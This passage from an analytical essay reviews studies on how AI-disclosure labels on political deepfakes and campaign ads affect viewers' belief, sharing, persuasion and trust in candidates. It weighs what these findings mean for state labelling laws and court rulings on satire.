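The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, labelling the image as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labelling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second, the largest drop, 0.34, came from a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. State laws vary in the same way. California's AB 2355 requires campaigns to disclose that they used AI, whereas Vermont's notice states that the speech or conduct "did not occur". The experiments suggest that Vermont's approach would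 make people more sceptical, although they did not test its wording.

Labels had less effect on what people planned to do. The label that mentioned only AI lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. A label is therefore unlikely to stop a fake from spreading, but it can make viewers more doubtful if it stays attached. This supports California's argument for putting the notice inside the video, where Elon Musk could not have left it out just by writing a new post.

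The same results weaken the case for lettering as large as California's, since a small banner outside the picture had a measurable effect. But some participants said they overlooked the banner at first, and people scrolling through a busy feed would probably miss it more often. A state might reasonably require a label that is more visible than the banner but doesn't cover the screen.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested still images in late 2023, when fewer people knew about generative AI, and showed each participant only one post. Labels could have a weaker effect on someone who has seen hundreds of labelled videos. The researchers also note that labelling some fakes might make unlabelled ones look authentic. If so, exempting satire from labelling could make realistic satire more convincing in states where serious fakes carry a notice. That would be a good argument against Vermont's exemption,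 but the experiments did not test for this effect.

### Labels on claims that are true

Labels can also make people doubt true information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. They assumed the label meant that AI had produced the whole story without human involvement, not that the headline was false.

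The drop in sharing differs from the result for images. One plausible reason is that people share a headline largely for its information but may share a striking picture because it is entertaining. Political parody is also entertaining, so an AI label might do little to limit its audience.

Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that the foundation of a consultants' trade association found that an AI disclosure made viewers more mistrustful of a political ad's message even when the ad contained no AI content. The association's members make campaign ads and have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but the foundation's finding agrees with the academic one.

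These results support part of Dan Bartel's objection to Montana's label. He feared that a notice on his mailer would make voters doubt a true statement about a senator's vote, and people who are suspicious of a message's form do seem to doubt its content too. Viewers could likewise doubt James Talarico's real posts in the Republican ad.

### Labels on arguments and opinions

The experiments so far mainly tested whether people believed a factual claim. Most political satire is meant to change opinions, and labels seem to have less effect on those. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans written messages on policy questions, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views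 by almost 10 percentage points on average. They were just as persuasive when labeled as written by AI as when labeled as written by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

This makes sense, because a good argument is still good if a machine wrote it. Similarly, viewers can learn from a label on the dance ad that John Cornyn never waltzed with Jasmine Crockett, but the label gives them no reason to reject Ken Paxton's claim that Cornyn was too friendly with Democrats. The comparison is limited, though, because written policy arguments are very different from video ridicule.

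Video may add an emotional effect that a label does not remove. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic. California and Hawaii made a similar claim in court, although it weakens the case for labels. A state could still defend a label as a way to correct false beliefs, the effect Wittenberg and colleagues measured.

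### Which candidate a label hurts

New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested labels on campaign ads in 2024. More than 1,000 participants watched ads by fictional candidates and found the candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the ads carried an AI disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. With attack ads, the label harmed the attacker more than the target. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the centre and co-wrote the study, said participants rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy than the one who made the ad.

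Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* presents this as a fair response from voters who dislike being misled by politicians. It is fair when the ad is deceptive, but in a state that also requires labels on harmless uses, the penalty could fall on a candidate who used AI for a background or an obvious joke. Participants in both parties still preferred disclaimers whenever an ad used AI, even innocuously. Adam Silver, who chairs California's campaign regulator, worries that people will stop reading labels if every ad has one, and the survey preference does not rule that out.

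The study also compared the wording that Michigan and Florida require. Brennen told Marketplace (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024) that people who saw Michigan's label, which uses the word "manipulated", generally guessed that the video had been edited by ordinary means, and didn't assume AI unless the label mentioned it. A legislature that wants voters to know that an event never happened can therefore leave AI out of the notice. That wording would also suit a law that covers fakes made by any method.

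If labels hurt the sponsor, campaigns have a reason to leave them off. This could help explain why so few of the ads in Wesleyan's count had one, and it suggests that voluntary labelling would do little. But the experiment probably exaggerates the penalty in a real race, because voters had no existing opinion of the fictional candidates, while most Texans already had one of Paxton.

Voters also have to notice the label, and Brennen told Jackson that they typically don't. People in an experiment usually pay closer attention than someone half-watching television. A label that most viewers miss won't ruin a joke or lose the sponsor much support, but it won't protect many voters either. A larger label increases both the protection and the burden, so courts and legislatures have to judge what size is right.

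### Whether a label spoils the joke

Judge Mendez thought a mandatory label would "kill the joke", and Judge Park agreed. None of the experiments described here appears to have tested a label on AI political parody or measured whether people found anything funny. Wittenberg and colleagues deliberately used misleading images and call for research on AI content that is not misleading, since much of it exists for entertainment.

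Their results do not apply directly to satire, because a label on a misleading image works by correcting a mistake, and most viewers of the Batman video have not made one. The benefit of labelling it would be close to zero, while any damage to the humour would affect everyone watching. With the Harris parody, a label could help the viewers who were fooled and might slightly annoy the rest. Whether a label is worthwhile depends on how many people are in each group, so an experiment should measure belief and amusement in the same viewers.

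Such an experiment could show people one realistic parody in four versions: without a label, with the word "parody" in the title, with a small notice in the frame, and with a notice the size California required. If the small notice corrected most of the false beliefs and people laughed as much as before, a state would have a much better case for requiring it. If the title worked equally well, the state would struggle to justify requiring a notice in the picture. If people found the parody clearly less funny with even the small notice, that would support the judges.

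The labelling studies suggest two drawbacks that the judges did not discuss in detail. A label might make viewers trust a satirist less, as it did with the fictional candidates, and it might make them doubt the facts on which a joke depends. For a satirist making a political point, those effects could matter more than a weaker punchline.

### Whether the ads changed votes

Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI ads, and the party suffered heavy losses in the midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought afterward that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads. Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won his Senate race.

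His victory shows that the deepfakes were not enough to beat him, but they may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how he would have done without them, and Republicans lost many races for reasons unrelated to AI. Massie's defeat was similarly weak evidence that AI ads work.

Brennen told Jackson that political ads seldom change minds, which is a better reason for doubt. An AI ad also has to overcome the public's dislike of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on his opponent's real quotes. In a Marist survey from March 2026, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

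An ad can help a campaign without changing anyone's mind if it moves existing supporters to donate, volunteer or vote. Ads tend to matter more in small races, where voters know less about the candidates. A fake like the ones about Jason Tunney in Michigan could therefore do more damage than a much more popular video about a famous senator.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) wrote in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 election that many had predicted, but that limited data and poor disclosure of ads made firm conclusions difficult. The Wesleyan counts have since supplied some of the missing data on how often campaigns use AI. Measuring the effect on votes would require something like a campaign showing an AI ad in randomly chosen areas and an ordinary version in others, then comparing the results.
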